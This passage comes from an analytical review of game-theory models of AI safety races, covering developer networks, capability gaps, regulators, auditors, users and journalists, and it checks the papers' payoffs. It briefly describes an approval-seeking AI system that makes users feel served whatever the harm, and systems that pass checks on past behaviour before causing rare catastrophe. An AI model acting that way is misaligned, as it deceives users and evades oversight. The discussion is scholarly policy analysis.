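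*Cooperating against Catastrophe* is more optimistic. It models a proposal that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made in September 2026 to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. In one equilibrium, the leading firm moves a chosen distance ahead of safety research and then pauses, without a contract requiring it to, until either safety research or its rival catches up. The two models differ partly because these firms keep adjusting to each other's progress, whereas the laboratories in the other model choose a fixed research share for the whole race. When firms can respond to each other, matching a rival's restraint can be worthwhile, but they have to know how far the rival has got. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that hidden capabilities make such pacing harder to sustain.

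Regulation could make a pledge credible. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), one developer builds a general AI model and another adapts it. A minimum safety standard can raise both developers' profits and make the product safer, because each can count on the other's investment. Both would then have reason to ask for regulation. But a standard below the level of safety they would have chosen anyway can lead the first developer to cut its investment, leaving the product less safe than it would be without regulation.

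## Networks and differences among developers

Real companies compete with some firms but not others, so a later version of the race model replaces the well-mixed population with a network. Each developer races only with its neighbours and copies only them. A developer's *degree* is the number of neighbours it has, and a *hub* is a developer with far more neighbours than most.

*Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (2022) compared three kinds of population. Theodor Cimpeanu of Teesside wrote it with Santos and the three other researchers who developed the baseline model.

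- The well-mixed population has 100 developers, all linked to one another.
- The *square lattice* has 1,024 developers on a 32 by 32 grid. Each has four neighbours, and opposite edges of the grid join up.
- The *scale-free network* has 1,000 developers with four links on average, very unevenly spread. The share of developers with *k* links is proportional to *k*⁻³, so those with 20 links are about an eighth as common as those with 10.

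Two growth rules produce the scale-free networks. Under the first, each newcomer links to two existing developers, favouring those that already have many links. About half the developers end up with only two links, while the best connected one usually has more than 50. Under the second, a newcomer picks an existing link at random and connects to the developers at both ends. The number of links per developer varies in a similar way, but the network is highly *clustered*, meaning that a developer's neighbours are often linked to each other too.

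Each simulation starts with every developer randomly set to "always safe" or "always unsafe". In each time step, the model picks a developer and one of its neighbours. Each one's payoff is the total it earns from racing with all its own neighbours, and the first copies the second with the probability given by the Fermi rule. The selection strength β is 1, and the prize, market, cost and race lengths are those of the baseline paper. Cimpeanu and colleagues ran each case 25 times, on ten different networks for each scale-free type.

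The table summarises how common unsafe work was in each zone.

| Race and zone | Well-mixed or lattice | Scale-free |
|---|---|---|
| Short, innovation | Mostly unsafe | Mostly unsafe |
| Short, dilemma | Mostly unsafe; slightly safer on the lattice near the top of the zone | Much less unsafe work, except at the lowest risks |
| Short, compliance | Mostly safe | Mostly safe |
| Long, where unsafe work pays the group but imitation favours safety | Mostly safe | More unsafe work |
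| Long, compliance | Mostly safe | Some unsafe work just above the boundary |

Unequal connections among developers reduce the dilemma in short races but do not remove it. In long races, they make developers less cautious, which usually raises average earnings, though caution sometimes falls too far. Clustering strengthens both effects.

The well-mixed results match the baseline thresholds, although the two measure different things. The baseline describes how a population divides its time over the very long run, while the simulations have no mutation and show where a population that starts half safe ends up. The two agree because the risk-dominant strategy is the one that earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe developers, which is where the simulations start.

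### Why a lattice changes so little

On a lattice, safe developers can cluster and race mostly with one another. Clustering often protects cooperators in other games, but it hardly helps in the race model because of the payoffs.

If a safe region and an unsafe region meet along a straight border, a safe developer on the border has three safe neighbours and one unsafe one. With the worked example's values, it earns 3 × 51 + 0.6, or 153.6. The unsafe developer opposite has three unsafe neighbours and one safe one, and earns 383.4 · (1 − *p_r*). The safe developer earns more if the setback risk *p_r* is above 0.60, well below the usual imitation threshold of 0.78.

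Developers change strategy one at a time, so the border between safe and unsafe developers forms steps as it moves. At the corner of a step, a safe developer has two safe and two unsafe neighbours, and so does the unsafe developer next to it. Comparing their payoffs gives the same condition as risk dominance, so the threshold is again 0.78. Because the border moves mainly at its corners, the lattice changes the result only slightly. Cimpeanu and colleagues found the same when they gave each developer eight neighbours.

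Lattices matter more in some other games. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) models players who can attack and defend. On a lattice, they defend themselves without attacking under a much wider range of conditions.

### How hubs soften the dilemma

A hub with 40 neighbours takes part in 40 races, and the model adds up its earnings from all of them. The next table shows the total at a risk of 0.6.

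| The hub's neighbours | Safe hub | Unsafe hub |
|---|---|---|
| Half safe, half unsafe | 1,032 | 1,835 |
| All following the hub's example | 2,040 | 1,232 |

A neighbour with four links can earn at most 244, so it will copy the hub whatever the hub does. Together, the hub's neighbours also compare themselves with it far more often than it reconsiders its own conduct, ten times as often if each has four links.

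Hubs, or developers with many connections, weaken the dilemma because their neighbours copy them before the hubs compare earnings with each other. An unsafe hub earns more at first, but its neighbours then stop taking precautions too, leaving it no safe rivals to beat. A safe hub's earnings rise as its neighbours copy it. When two equally well-connected hubs later compare earnings, the safe one therefore earns more at any risk above the group threshold of 0.34.

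Hubs also make it easier for safe conduct to start. At a risk of 0.6, a safe developer with links to four similar developers earns more than its unsafe neighbours only if at least three of the four are safe. A safe hub with 40 links also needs only three safe neighbours.

This argument applies when the hubs are equally large and their neighbours have time to copy them. At a risk of 0.6, an unsafe hub earns more than a safe one if it has at least 1.7 times as many links, even after all its neighbours have copied it. The largest hub's conduct can therefore decide the outcome, and that hub may start out unsafe. This may be one reason why the scale-free networks do little for safety near the bottom of the dilemma zone, where unsafe hubs lose less by having unsafe neighbours.

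The same reasoning explains the drawback in long races. In one published case, the chance of discovery is 0.6 and the setback risk is 0.3. A safe hub with safe neighbours earns 1 per race, while an unsafe hub with unsafe neighbours earns 0.9. An unsafe hub needs only 12 per cent more links to earn more in total than a safe one, so unsafe work can persist even where developers would earn more by working safely.

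### Committed safe developers

If most developers imitate hubs, a regulator might need to influence only a few developers. Cimpeanu and colleagues tested this idea by converting some developers to stay safe whatever they or their neighbours earn. They started with the best connected developers and stopped after converting a tenth of the population.

In a short race with a risk of 0.5, which lies in the dilemma zone, unsafe work fell sharply as hubs became committed to safety. Converting the next best connected developers had a smaller effect, and the gains then levelled off. Converting these moderately connected developers first and the hubs last did not produce the same sharp fall.

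At a risk of 0.1, where developers earn more from unsafe work, committed hubs reduced such work much more gradually. Cimpeanu and colleagues therefore see hubs as a good target for a regulator that does not know the risk, because converting the first few brings the benefit in the dilemma zone with only a small loss in the innovation zone.

Developers committed to safety have little effect on others in a population without hubs. In the supplement to their preprint, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) made a tenth of a well-mixed population permanently safe, and the other developers' behaviour hardly changed. In a short race with a risk of 0.5, which is below the best-reply threshold, unsafe developers have no reason to copy safe ones.

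Having more developers committed to safe conduct can help at higher risks. At a risk of 0.75, safe conduct starts to spread once 59 per cent of developers are safe. If half of the other developers are safe at the start, a committed share of 18 per cent is enough to reach that level. At a risk of 0.70, the committed share would have to be 62 per cent.

In long races, placing one committed developer out of 1,000 at the largest hub made the whole population safe in most runs. Monitoring partly explains this. With a discovery chance of 0.6, a safe developer earns 2.04 per round against an unsafe rival, while two unsafe developers earn 1.28 each before setbacks, so the committed hub is very profitable and widely copied. The setup also favours this outcome because there is no mutation to bring unsafe work back once it has disappeared, while the committed developer can always reintroduce safe work.

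Such influence can lower developers' average payoff in the model. At a risk of 0.1 in this long race, developers in an unsafe population earn an average of 1.15 each, but a single committed hub can move them all to safe work, where they earn 1.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also tested whether government support could make a few committed hubs more effective. They made a tenth of the hubs permanently safe, which may mean only one or two developers in a network of this size. They then either raised these hubs' earnings by 200 per round, as if they had become faster, or gave them ten million so that their neighbours would always imitate them. The money worked better at low risk and the extra speed at high risk, but neither had much effect, and the dilemma remained. This is probably because a neighbour who copies a subsidised hub adopts its precautions without receiving its subsidy, and so has no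 extra earnings to lead its own neighbours to copy it.

### Does the effect survive other assumptions?

Hubs have an advantage because each developer's payoffs are summed over all its neighbours. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's total payoff by its number of neighbours, scale-free networks behaved much like lattices and well-mixed populations. In part of the long-race range, they even produced more unsafe work where it was undesirable. The paper's abstract concludes that unequal connections lessen the need for regulation, but it does not mention these results.

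Ichinose and Sayama (2014), in *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, compared summed and averaged payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma among 5,000 players. Cooperation spread from players with few links and from players with many when payoffs were summed, but mostly from those with few when payoffs were averaged.

Adding up a developer's payoffs across races is reasonable if it competes in 40 markets and can win 40 prizes. But this assumes that the developer moves at full speed in every race without dividing its engineers or computing power among them. A company in ten times as many races as its rivals would therefore have to be ten times as large.

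Even a modest fee for each link can undo the advantage. In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* (2007), Masuda charged players a fee for every game. Two cooperators earned 1 each before the fee. Once the fee reached 0.24, players with few links began to lead those with many, and at a fee of 1 the scale-free network no longer helped cooperation. On a network where everyone has the same number of links, the fee made no difference because it reduced everyone's earnings equally.

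Masuda's explanation of why hubs favour cooperation also fits the AI race only in part. In his game, two defectors earn nothing from each other, so a defecting hub whose neighbours have all copied it earns nothing and soon copies one of the few that do better. In the race at a risk of 0.6, such an unsafe hub still earns 1,232, far more than any small neighbour, so only another hub can convert it.

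Results also depend on how many developers are safe at the start. Cimpeanu and colleagues began with about half the developers safe, as most network studies do. Ichinose and Sayama instead began with no cooperators and let them arise by mutation, and cooperation ended at lower levels than in earlier studies. It fell further in a game where a cooperator facing a defector does worse than two defectors do, which is also true of the AI race. In that game, cooperation survived only when the temptation to defect was small. The published simulations are therefore better evidence of how a divided industry would develop than of how an unsafe one could recover.

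The links in the race model never change, though real companies can enter a market, leave it or stop working with a partner. In *Complex cooperative networks from evolutionary preferential attachment* (2008), the network grows in a way that depends on how well its members do. Strong selection produces scale-free networks with a high level of cooperation, but cooperators and defectors occupy very different positions than they do on a fixed network. A policy that relies on hubs being safe might therefore not work on a network that grows this way.

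The effect of agreements seems to depend less on the network. A doctoral thesis that Han supervised at Teesside, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Technology Adoption Coordination and the Application of Commitment* (2023), studies firms that choose which technology to adopt. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* describes a version of this game in which two firms each invest in a high or a low technology, and strong competition makes it better for them to choose different ones. The thesis reports that binding commitments improved coordination on both lattices and scale-free networks. Without commitments, coordination was slightly better on scale-free networks. With commitments, it was equally good on both in a very competitive market, and slightly worse on scale-free networks when competition was weak. This coordination game has no race or risk of disaster, so the results only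 suggest that safety agreements might also work about equally well on different networks.

### Faster and slower developers

Hubs differ from other developers only in that they enter more races, and their speeds, risk and prizes are the same. But a laboratory with more computing power or better staff might be faster than its rivals even when it takes precautions.

The table uses the baseline payoffs to show the effect of such a lead in a short race. It gives the setback risk above which each developer would take precautions if its rival did. The calculation assumes that one developer is faster than the other, that skipping precautions multiplies either one's speed by 1.5, and that nobody discovers unsafe work.

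| Leader's speed when both are safe (slower rival = 1) | Leader is safe above | Slower rival is safe above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no lead) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.2 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.81 |

A small lead gives both developers more reason to skip precautions than they would have in an even race. If both take precautions, the slower developer is sure to lose, but it can overtake the leader by skipping them. It has no half-share of the prize to protect, as it would in an even race, so it takes the chance unless failure is almost certain. The leader then loses the prize unless it also skips precautions.

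When the leader is ahead by 2, the slower developer can't win even by skipping precautions. The leader wins the prize whether or not it takes precautions, and would skip them only to win sooner. If it cared about its total earnings instead of its average per round, it would take precautions at almost any level of risk. The slower developer may still skip precautions to save their cost, but only the income from intermediate products is then at stake. A policy that narrows a large lead without closing it, for instance by giving the slower developer more computing power, could therefore make a short race more dangerous.

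*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes a capability gap in a classical game between two states that choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. The outcome also depends on the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology and how uncertain the technology is. That harm can exceed the benefit of winning, so a state might favour a moratorium out of self-interest.

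Developers that start out equal can also become unequal during a race. The strategies "always safe" and "always unsafe" do not depend on who is ahead, but Fernández Domingos and Han found that falling behind made human players more likely to choose unsafe work.

### What the links could represent

In the race model, two linked developers compete for a prize and can also see and copy each other's conduct. In the AI industry, developers often have one of these relations without the other. A start-up that makes medical software may adopt the testing methods of a large laboratory it never competes with, and two direct competitors may hide their methods from each other.

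*When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026) models firms that adopt digital technology after seeing adopters do well. It treats the reach of the network through which firms observe one another separately from the number and position of the first adopters. A similar separation in the race model would show whether a safe developer needs many competitors to be influential or only many observers.

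If links represent competition, a hub is a company that competes in many separate markets, such as search, coding assistants and medical imaging, with a different rival and a different prize in each. This describes a large technology company better than a laboratory with a single goal. In a race to build the first human-level AI, all the contenders seek the same prize, so the network has no hubs, and there are far fewer contenders than the 1,000 developers in the simulations. Each additional rival in such a race also makes safe work harder to sustain, whereas on the network it gives a hub another prize to compete for and therefore more influence.

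Links could also represent partnerships, which form different patterns in different industries. In *Environmental Demands and the Emergence of Social Structure*, Tatarynowicz, Sytch and Gulati (2016) studied why networks of technology partnerships between firms differed across six industries, including chemicals, microelectronics and biotechnology, from 1983 to 1999. A scale-free network is therefore an assumption to check for each part of the AI industry.

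Cimpeanu and colleagues recommend investigating the real network of developers before regulating. They also suggest making connections more unequal to escape the dilemma. This second suggestion is much riskier, because it would give a few companies more influence over everyone else's conduct before anyone knew whether those companies would act safely.

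## Regulators, users and the media

The race models described so far treat the behaviour of customers and regulators as fixed. Customers buy whatever is on sale unless someone exposes it, and regulators appear only as a penalty or a fixed chance of discovery. Since 2023, Han and collaborators have built models in which users, regulators, auditors or journalists also have strategies and can change them.

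These models have several populations, and each player copies only others of its own kind. For example, a regulator that earns little imitates a more successful regulator. The populations still affect one another through their payoffs. If developers become less safe, users earn less from adopting AI and some stop, which reduces what developers earn.

### Eight combinations

In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) model a game between one user, one developer and one regulator, matched at random. The user adopts the developer's AI system or refuses it, and the paper calls adoption *trust*. The developer takes safety precautions or skips them, and the regulator enforces the safety rules or avoids the expense of enforcement.

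The table gives the payoffs, with numbers for one case from the paper. A safe product is worth *b_U* = 4 to the user, a sale is worth *b_P* = 4 to the developer, and each adoption brings the regulator *b_R* = 4 in funding. Precautions cost the developer *c_P* = 0.5, and enforcement costs the regulator *c_R* = 0.5. If the user adopts an unsafe product, an enforcing regulator always catches the developer and imposes a fine of *u* = 1.5, which costs the regulator *v* = 0.5 to administer. An unsafe product is worth ε*b_U* to the user, where ε is a fraction that can be negative (it is unrelated to the signing cost in the commitment model).

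| User | Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts | Safe | Enforces | *b_U* = 4 | *b_P* − *c_P* = 3.5 | *b_R* − *c_R* = 3.5 |
| Adopts | Safe | Lax | *b_U* = 4 | *b_P* − *c_P* = 3.5 | *b_R* = 4 |
| Adopts | Unsafe | Enforces | ε*b_U* | *b_P* − *u* = 2.5 | *b_R* − *c_R* − *v* = 3 |
| Adopts | Unsafe | Lax | ε*b_U* | *b_P* = 4 | *b_R* = 4 |
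| Refuses | Safe | Enforces | 0 | −*c_P* = −0.5 | −*c_R* = −0.5 |
| Refuses | Safe | Lax | 0 | −*c_P* = −0.5 | 0 |
| Refuses | Unsafe | Enforces | 0 | 0 | −*c_R* = −0.5 |
| Refuses | Unsafe | Lax | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the model by Alalawi and colleagues, developers do not race each other, and there is no prize for finishing first. The researchers acknowledge that the model does not fully capture competition between AI companies.

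### Why enforcement disappears

When two rows differ only in the regulator's conduct, the lax regulator earns more. Regulators therefore copy the lax ones until none enforces the rules. Developers then never pay a fine, so those that skip precautions earn 0.5 more than those that take them, and safe development disappears too.

Whether users then keep adopting depends on how bad an unsafe product is. If ε is 0.2, it still gives them a payoff of 0.8, so they keep adopting it. If ε is −0.5, their payoff is −2, so they stop, and everyone earns nothing. With safe products and enforcement, users would earn 4 and developers and regulators 3.5 each. A larger fine would not help, because no regulators are left to impose it.

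This result assumes that a regulator's funding does not depend on how well it does its job. Alalawi and colleagues include both public bodies and private audit firms to which a government delegates enforcement. An audit firm that saves money by checking less may well prosper and lead others to copy it. A public agency with a legal duty to enforce may be less inclined to copy a cheaper one abroad.

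### Rewarding regulators for catches

The first remedy is a government payment, *b_fo*, to a regulator that catches an unsafe developer. If the payment is 2, the regulator earns 5 by catching an unsafe developer and 4 by being lax. A regulator facing a safe developer still loses 0.5 by enforcing the rules.

If every user adopts AI, regulators do better by enforcing when more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers do better by being safe when more than a third of regulators enforce. When few regulators enforce and most developers are unsafe, regulators begin to enforce because there are many developers to catch. Developers respond by becoming safe. Regulators then have nobody to catch and stop enforcing, and developers go back to skipping precautions.

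Alalawi and colleagues call this a stable limit cycle, although in their equations the size of the swings depends on where the populations start. Wherever they start, the share of unsafe developers averages *c_R*/(*b_fo* − *v*), or one third, over a cycle, and the share of enforcing regulators averages *c_P*/*u*, also one third. Doubling the fine would therefore halve average enforcement and leave the average share of unsafe developers unchanged. Raising the reward from 2 to 5.5 would reduce the average share of unsafe developers to one tenth.

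These averages, calculated here from the paper's payoffs, apply to very large populations. With 100 players of each kind, β at 0.1 and rare mutation, doubling the fine does reduce unsafe work, from 34 to 27 per cent of the time.

The reward fails if unsafe products harm users. Users leave when too many developers are unsafe, regulators then catch nobody, and the industry stays in the state where nobody adopts. For this case, the preprint also lists full adoption with safe developers and no enforcement as a stable state. That must be a mistake, because any developer could save 0.5 by skipping precautions.

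### Trust that depends on the regulator

In the second remedy, *conditional* users know which regulators enforce the rules and adopt a product only if its regulator does. A lax regulator then loses its funding of 4 from these users, far more than the 0.5 it saves by not enforcing the rules.

This gives regulators a reason to enforce even when every developer is safe. The state in which all users adopt, developers build safely and regulators enforce is stable without government rewards if the fine exceeds the cost of precautions (*u* > *c_P*) and the regulator's funding exceeds the cost of enforcement (*b_R* > *c_R*).

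Conditional users can also revive an industry that has collapsed. They don't adopt AI while regulators are lax, so they lose nothing and their number can grow by chance. Once they exceed a seventh of all users, regulators do better by enforcing the rules. Developers are still unsafe, though, and users who trust the first good regulators lose 2 each. With ε at −0.5, β at 0.1 and populations of 100, about two out of three recoveries fail because users abandon AI before developers become safe. When a recovery succeeds, it lasts a very long time, because an unsafe newcomer then takes over the developer population only about once in 210,000 attempts. In the long run, users adopt safe, regulated products about 99.9 per cent of the time.

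Alalawi and colleagues report that conditional trust fails when enforcement is expensive. If enforcement costs 5, a regulator loses 1 even when every user adopts the product. Conditional trust can then make users worse off, because they refuse products that would have been worth 0.8 to them even without precautions.

The 99.9 per cent also depends on limiting users to two strategies, adopting conditionally and refusing everything. If they can also adopt everything, as they could before, the share of time in which users adopt safe products falls to about 44 per cent, and for about half the time nobody adopts anything. When all regulators enforce and all developers are safe, users who adopt everything earn 4, the same as conditional users, so they can spread by drift. Regulators then have no reason to enforce. Punishers have the same problem with safe developers who never punish.

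The remedy also requires the regulator's income to depend on adoption. A regulator with a fixed budget would lose nothing when cautious users stayed away, so their caution would give it no reason to enforce the rules. But a regulator whose income depends on adoption also profits when users wrongly believe that it enforces the rules, and it may find improving its image cheaper than improving its inspections. The model excludes this possibility by assuming that users always know whether the regulator enforces the rules. Alalawi and colleagues recommend that governments help users form reliable impressions of regulators, for example by registering AI models so that users know which evaluation applies to which system.

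### Paying auditors to find nothing

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds a market of private auditors to the race between developers. Governments set safety targets, and each developer must hire an auditor to show that it meets them. Careless auditors never catch an unsafe developer. A careful auditor spends 1 unit more and catches an unsafe developer with a probability of 0.6. A developer that is caught has to slow down to half the speed of a safe one.

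Developers see how careful their auditor is before they choose, so they can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when the auditor is careful. With the baseline's example values and a setback risk of 0.6, the threat of being caught makes safety the better choice for a developer with a careful auditor, whatever its rival does.

Bova and colleagues compare two ways for a government to pay auditors. A *bounty* rewards an auditor only for catching unsafe work. With a *vigilant* payment, the government pays every auditor but takes the money back from any who missed unsafe work. The table shows what an auditor earns if the payment is 1.2.

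| Developers are | Bounty, careful auditor | Bounty, careless auditor | Vigilant, careful auditor | Vigilant, careless auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

In the last row, which is the most important, a careful auditor deters these developers, so it finds nothing and collects no bounty. Under the vigilant payment it still earns money, while a careless auditor has to return its payment. The payment must be greater than the extra cost of being careful, which is 1 here.

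Bova and colleagues find that bounties have a negligible effect in the long run. Auditors paid bounties lose interest in improving their methods once they have deterred unsafe work, and may then miss new risks. Bova and colleagues compare this to the position of credit rating agencies before the 2007–8 financial crisis. Vigilant payments make many auditors careful in the dilemma zone, but some remain careless. One reason is that when developers are safe regardless of their auditor, as in the first row, a careless auditor earns 1 more than a careful one. Auditors become complacent, and unsafe work can then return.

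The comparison makes bounties look less effective than they could be because it sets the bounty too low. A bounty of 1.2 with a detection rate of 0.6 brings in only 0.72 on average, so a careful auditor loses money even when every developer is unsafe. If the bounty were above 1.67, careful auditors would profit from an unsafe industry, but they would then deter unsafe development and lose their income. This would create a cycle like the one that rewards produce in *Trust AI Regulation?*, where the reward is also a bounty. Both models therefore suggest that paying for catches cannot sustain safety, since a small payment achieves nothing and a larger one achieves safety only part of the time.

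Vigilant payments require the government to discover what auditors have missed. In the model, it always does. If it found only some of the failures, a careless auditor would keep its payment whenever the government missed one. With a payment of 1.2, the government would have to find at least five failures in six to make careful auditing worthwhile, and if it found only half, the payment would have to exceed 2. Finding a failure may be easier once a product is in use than before release, but by then the harm may have happened. Bova and colleagues accept that the scheme needs a government that can monitor AI companies independently.

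Bova and colleagues also compare the market with a government that audits developers directly and is always careful. Direct auditing removes the dilemma zone completely, but it also slows developers in the innovation zone, where private auditors would mostly not be careful. They therefore prefer the market when the risk is uncertain. This preference depends on the innovation zone, which shrinks quickly when outsiders bear part of the harm. They find that over-regulation is no longer an important concern once such harm is large enough.

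### Journalists as regulators

Users usually have to learn about developers and regulators from someone else. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds commentators, such as journalists, as a fourth population that recommends for or against adopting a product. Users either follow the recommendation or refuse all products.

A commentator who investigates pays *c_I* and is always right. One who does not investigate is wrong with probability *p_w*. When a user follows the recommendation, a correct one improves the commentator's reputation by *b_I* and a wrong one damages it by *c_w*. If a share *y* of users follow recommendations, investigation pays if

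*y* · *p_w* · (*b_I* + *c_w*) > *c_I*.

In one of the paper's cases, commentators who don't investigate make wrong recommendations half the time. They gain 1 in reputation for a correct recommendation and lose 1 for a wrong one, and an investigation costs 0.5. Commentators then investigate only if more than half the users are listening. If an investigation cost 5, they would not investigate even if everyone listened and a correct recommendation were worth 5 to them.

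Commentators can investigate developers or regulators. If they investigate developers, an unsafe developer loses its customers, which lowers its payoff by 4, compared with 1.5 for a fine. Safe development is then stable without any enforcement, provided that a sale is worth more than the precautions cost and enough users listen to the commentators to make investigation worthwhile. The paper's list of stable outcomes omits this one, but it follows from the payoffs, and Balabanova and colleagues also find it when they assume that all commentators are honest.

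If commentators investigate regulators instead of developers, the result is much like conditional trust. Safety still depends on fines, so the fine must exceed the cost of precautions and the regulator's funding must exceed the cost of enforcement. Reporting on developers therefore works under a wider range of conditions in this model. Reporting on them may be harder in practice, because a journalist can more easily find out whether an agency carried out an inspection than whether an AI system is safe.

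Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, remove the regulator from the model. They mention a Google search feature that suggested adding glue to pizza sauce in May 2024. The answer spread on social media and then in the news, and Google changed the feature. The case needed no investigation because the advice was obviously absurd.

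Users in this model can adopt every product, refuse every product, pay for a good news source that is right with probability *q*, or follow a free source that is right half the time. In one of the paper's examples, *q* is 0.9 and the good source costs 0.05. Adopting a safe product gives the user a payoff of 0.4, and adopting an unsafe one gives −0.8.

With these values, users do best by paying for a reliable news source when between about 30 and 88 per cent of developers are safe. Below 30 per cent, they do better by refusing every product. Above 88 per cent, they do better by adopting every product, because the news source costs money and sometimes warns them against a safe one. The range narrows if news is more expensive or less reliable.

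The upper limit explains the cycles that Correia da Fonseca and colleagues find. When good reporting leads developers to take precautions, users stop paying for it and adopt every product. Developers then start to skip precautions, unsafe products become common, and good reporting is worth paying for again.

The lower limit explains why some populations never become safe. In a case where precautions cost 0.2, a population that started with half its developers safe settled into cycles, while one that started with 45 per cent safe collapsed until all products were unsafe and nobody used them. With another set of costs, 38.6 per cent of more than a million starting points tested led to this collapse. The exact figure may be unreliable, because the replicator equations printed in the paper contain an extra factor that belongs only in a model with two strategies. In simulations of finite populations,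 where players sometimes try something new, the collapse was not permanent.

Media coverage also failed to encourage safety when precautions were expensive. If every user followed the good source, a safe developer would make a sale 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 10 per cent. A sale is worth 0.4, so safety would be the more profitable choice only if precautions cost less than 0.32. In the simulations, where some users followed other strategies, the limit was about 0.25.

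### Trust as checking less often

Most of these models treat trust as a single decision to adopt a product. *Trust or Check?* instead has each user deal with the same developer for many rounds and defines trust as checking less often. This fits how people come to rely on a language model, checking its answers at first, then less often as they prove correct.

There are five kinds of user. Two never check whether the developer was safe, and either always adopt or never adopt. A third checks every round and adopts only if the developer was safe last time. A fourth starts the same way, but after a run of safe rounds it adopts by default and checks only occasionally. The fifth also starts the same way, but after a run of unsafe rounds it stops adopting and checks only occasionally.

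In an invented example, a safe product is worth 4 per round, each check reduces the user's payoff by 0.5, and the relationship lasts 50 rounds. Against a safe developer, a user who always checks averages 3.5. A user who checks every round for five safe rounds, then trusts the developer and checks one round in ten, averages 3.9. Trust therefore avoids four fifths of the loss from checking, but a user who never checks still does slightly better, averaging 4.

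When users check on developers, safety is more profitable even without fines. If precautions cost a developer 0.5 and a sale is worth 4, a safe developer earns 3.5 per round from every user who adopts. An unsafe developer sells to a checking user only once, for an average of 0.08 per round. But it earns 4 per round, minus any fine, from a user who adopts without checking, so with these users safety is more profitable only if the fine is more than 0.5.

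The paper finds three long-run outcomes: developers are unsafe and nobody adopts their products, developers are unsafe and users adopt anyway, or safe products are widely used. The third requires that fines exceed the extra cost of safety and that checks be cheap enough for users to make them at least occasionally. The payoffs suggest that such fines matter because they make safety worthwhile for developers once users adopt without checking, and that cheap checks matter because they let users try a product without much risk while many developers are still unsafe.

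Developers in this model are either always safe or always unsafe. This leaves out the most obvious way to abuse trust, in which a developer takes precautions until its users stop checking and then abandons those precautions. If a user still checked one round in ten, the developer would go undetected for nine rounds on average. An AI company could do this by updating its product after people have come to depend on it.

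### Choosing an audited AI

In the models so far, developers choose whether to make their products safe. Lewis-Sandy (2026), in *The Two Genie Game*, instead compares two AI systems with fixed policies and asks which one users will adopt. The first seeks approval by trying to make users feel that it has done what they wanted. The second checks each request for possible harm and may change or refuse it. The second system does less harm to other people but is less useful to the person making the request.

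Users realise in hindsight when a request was not fulfilled, and they tell one another. The community remembers the harm, so evidence against the approval-seeking system gradually accumulates. Users differ in how readily they take notice of other people's experience, and the audited system is favoured only when these differences follow certain patterns.

Even then, the audited system needs a critical number of users. Below that number the community drifts back to the approval-seeking system, and above it the audited system almost certainly takes over. The community also has a limited stock of a resource such as money, attention or patience, and the takeover has to finish before it runs out. That is possible only if the community is neither too small nor too large. Size here means the number of people with independent experiences, so a large group that repeats the same stories counts as small.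 A computer proof checker has verified the algebra, but some of the results about takeover times remain assumptions.

The audited system never chooses an action that its own audit scores as worse than refusing, or worse than doing exactly what the user asked. This protects the community only if the audit measures what the community cares about. An audit that counts deceit but not aggression would approve a change that removed one unit of deceit and added two of aggression, and people who minded both equally would be worse off. In the model, the community cannot switch back once everyone uses the audited system, so the harm from a badly designed audit would be permanent.

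### Who can see whether a product is safe

Each model gives someone reliable information about safety, or about the people who check it, and the results depend on who that is.

| Model | Who sees what | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Alalawi and colleagues, rewards | Enforcing regulators see whether a developer is safe | None |
| Alalawi and colleagues, conditional trust | Users also see whether a regulator enforces | None |
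| Bova and colleagues | Developers see how careful an auditor is, and the government sees what auditors miss | Careful auditors miss 40% of unsafe developers |
| Balabanova and colleagues | Commentators who investigate see what developers or regulators do | None for those who investigate |
| Correia da Fonseca and colleagues | Good news sources see whether a developer is safe | Wrong 10% of the time in the main examples |
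| *Trust or Check?* | Users who pay for a check see what the developer did | None |
| Lewis-Sandy | Users see harm afterwards and hear about it from others | Individual stories may not add up to a pattern at first |

All of them except *The Two Genie Game* assume that someone can find out about unsafe work before it does lasting damage. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice every day, but not for a system that could cause a rare catastrophe, because it would pass years of checks based on its past behaviour. Users would see it work well, recommend it, and check it less often. The models also count only the user's own losses, except in *The Two Genie Game* and the part of *Both eyes open* that adds harm to outsiders. A user who gains from a product that harms other people would therefore have no reason to refuse it.

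The most common finding is that successful checking removes the reason to check. Regulators run out of developers to catch, auditors become complacent and readers stop paying for news. Full safety is stable in models by Alalawi and colleagues and by Balabanova and colleagues, but both models exclude users who adopt everything. Their stability is therefore weaker evidence than the cycles in the model by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, which includes such users.

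A second recurring result is that a market in which nobody trusts AI can persist, because developers gain nothing from making safe products that nobody will buy. This result depends on a single payoff, the user's payoff from an unsafe product. If using an unsafe product is even slightly better for the user than using none, people adopt it anyway, and the danger is widespread use of unsafe AI. Both cases may occur with real products, since a user might lose nothing from a chatbot's mistakes in a recipe but a great deal from its mistakes about medicine.

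Whether users and journalists can substitute for regulation depends on how much of a developer's income comes from customers. In these models all of it does, so losing customers is a severe punishment. But in the baseline's short race, even losing every customer barely deters an unsafe developer, because the prize is worth far more than the market. Customers and the press could therefore restrain a company that depends on income from its current products, but they would have little influence over one that can finance itself until it wins the prize. Of these models, only the one in *Both eyes open* includes the prize, and its auditors work by slowing developers down.

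## Tests with people and with language models

The results so far follow from assumptions about how developers behave. Fernández Domingos and Han tested some of these assumptions by paying people to play a version of the race online. They registered their main hypotheses in May 2024, collected data from June 2024 to July 2025, and released the results in July 2026.

### The experiment

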